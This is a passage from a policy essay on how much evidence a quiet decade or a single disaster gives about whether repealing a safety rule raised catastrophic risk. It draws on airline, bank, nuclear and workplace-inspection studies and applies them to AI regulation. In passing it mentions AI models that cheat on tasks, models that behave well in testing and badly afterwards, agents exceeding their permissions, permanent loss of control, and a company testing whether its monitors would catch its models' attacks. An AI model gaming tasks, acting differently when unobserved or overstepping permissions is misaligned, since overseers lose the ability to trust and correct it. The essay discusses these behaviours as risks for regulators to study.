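Ten years without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the repeal was harmless, although its supporters would probably say it had done no harm. An observer who initially saw a 50% chance that the repeal had doubled the annual risk from 1% to 2% should lower that estimate only to 47%. Ruling out that doubling at the usual 95% standard would take 149 years without a catastrophe, or about 1,500 years if the risk had doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%.

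A disaster soon after a repeal is also weaker evidence that the repeal raised the risk than people tend to think. In the same example, a catastrophe in the first year is twice as likely if the risk doubled, so the observer should move from 50% to 67%. That is a much bigger shift than ten quiet years produce, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the repeal made no difference. Famous disasters are also a skewed sample of what happens after rules are relaxed, because nobody writes a report on the many cases where no disaster followed.

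The Boeing and bank investigations are persuasive for a different reason, which is that investigators traced how each failure happened and examined whether a particular check would have caught it. Barr could work out what the old rule would have required of Silicon Valley Bank, and the House committee could find the employee whose warning never reached the FAA. This method needs only one failure to study, but it requires good records, and investigators who already know the outcome can easily overstate how obvious the danger was. Anthropic did something similar for AI when it checked whether its current filters and monitors would have stopped its models' attacks in 2026.

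Researchers can also study smaller failures in the hope that whatever reduces them also reduces catastrophes. Hausman studied emergency shutdowns and fires, and says she presumes they rise and fall with the risk of a nuclear disaster. The airline studies give some reason to doubt such a presumption, because total accident counts did not reveal differences in fatal accidents. New airlines had about as many accidents in total as established ones, but by one count they had four times as many fatal accidents per million departures (0.90 against 0.22). Rose likewise found that more experienced airlines had fewer fatal accidents, while experience made little difference to the total.

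The link between small and large failures is even less certain for AI. A model trained to cheat less on office tasks might be just as likely to help with a weapon as before. Counts of minor incidents are most useful when people understand how those incidents could grow into major ones.

### How much each industry already knew

When Congress deregulated air fares in 1978, investigators had already been studying plane crashes for decades. The FAA could tell commuter airlines which equipment to carry and which skills to train because it knew what had caused earlier crashes. Workplace inspectors likewise look for known hazards such as unguarded machines. Bank supervisors have centuries of bank runs to learn from, but they still underestimated how quickly customers could move money with a phone.

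AI regulators know enough to write a few rules comparable to the FAA's equipment list, such as one requiring isolation during dangerous tests. Nobody can yet write a similar list for a model that behaves well during testing and badly afterwards.

This immaturity weakens the case for rules in one respect, because regulators who do not know which precautions work will require some useless ones, and removing those will not reduce safety. Inspections in California reduced injuries partly because the rules they enforced were sensible. Levine argues that costly rules with little effect on safety would have produced the opposite pattern, with job losses and little change in injuries.

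Companies in a young industry have fewer other safeguards when a safety rule disappears. Airlines in 1978 had experienced mechanics, established training and insurers who understood the risks, and much of that would have lasted for a while even without the FAA. The record of the newer airlines suggests that such experience saves lives. Every frontier AI developer is inexperienced by that standard, and each new model can behave in ways its predecessors did not, so lessons go out of date faster than they do with aircraft.

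These industries could also recover from their mistakes. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide after the second crash, and Congress tightened the certification rules in December 2020. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government protected its depositors within days. Legislators could likewise tighten the rules after an AI disaster that people managed to contain. But aviation and banking offer no guide to the permanent loss of control that Abiri fears, because neither industry has had a failure of that kind.

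For more ordinary harms, AI regulators could copy the inspection lotteries. Too few companies train frontier models for a useful lottery, but many thousands of organisations use AI agents. Officials could audit some of those organisations at random, collect the same records from audited and unaudited ones, and compare how often agents exceeded their permissions in each group. Within a few years they would know whether audits reduce such failures and what they cost, whereas it took decades to learn that much about workplace inspections.
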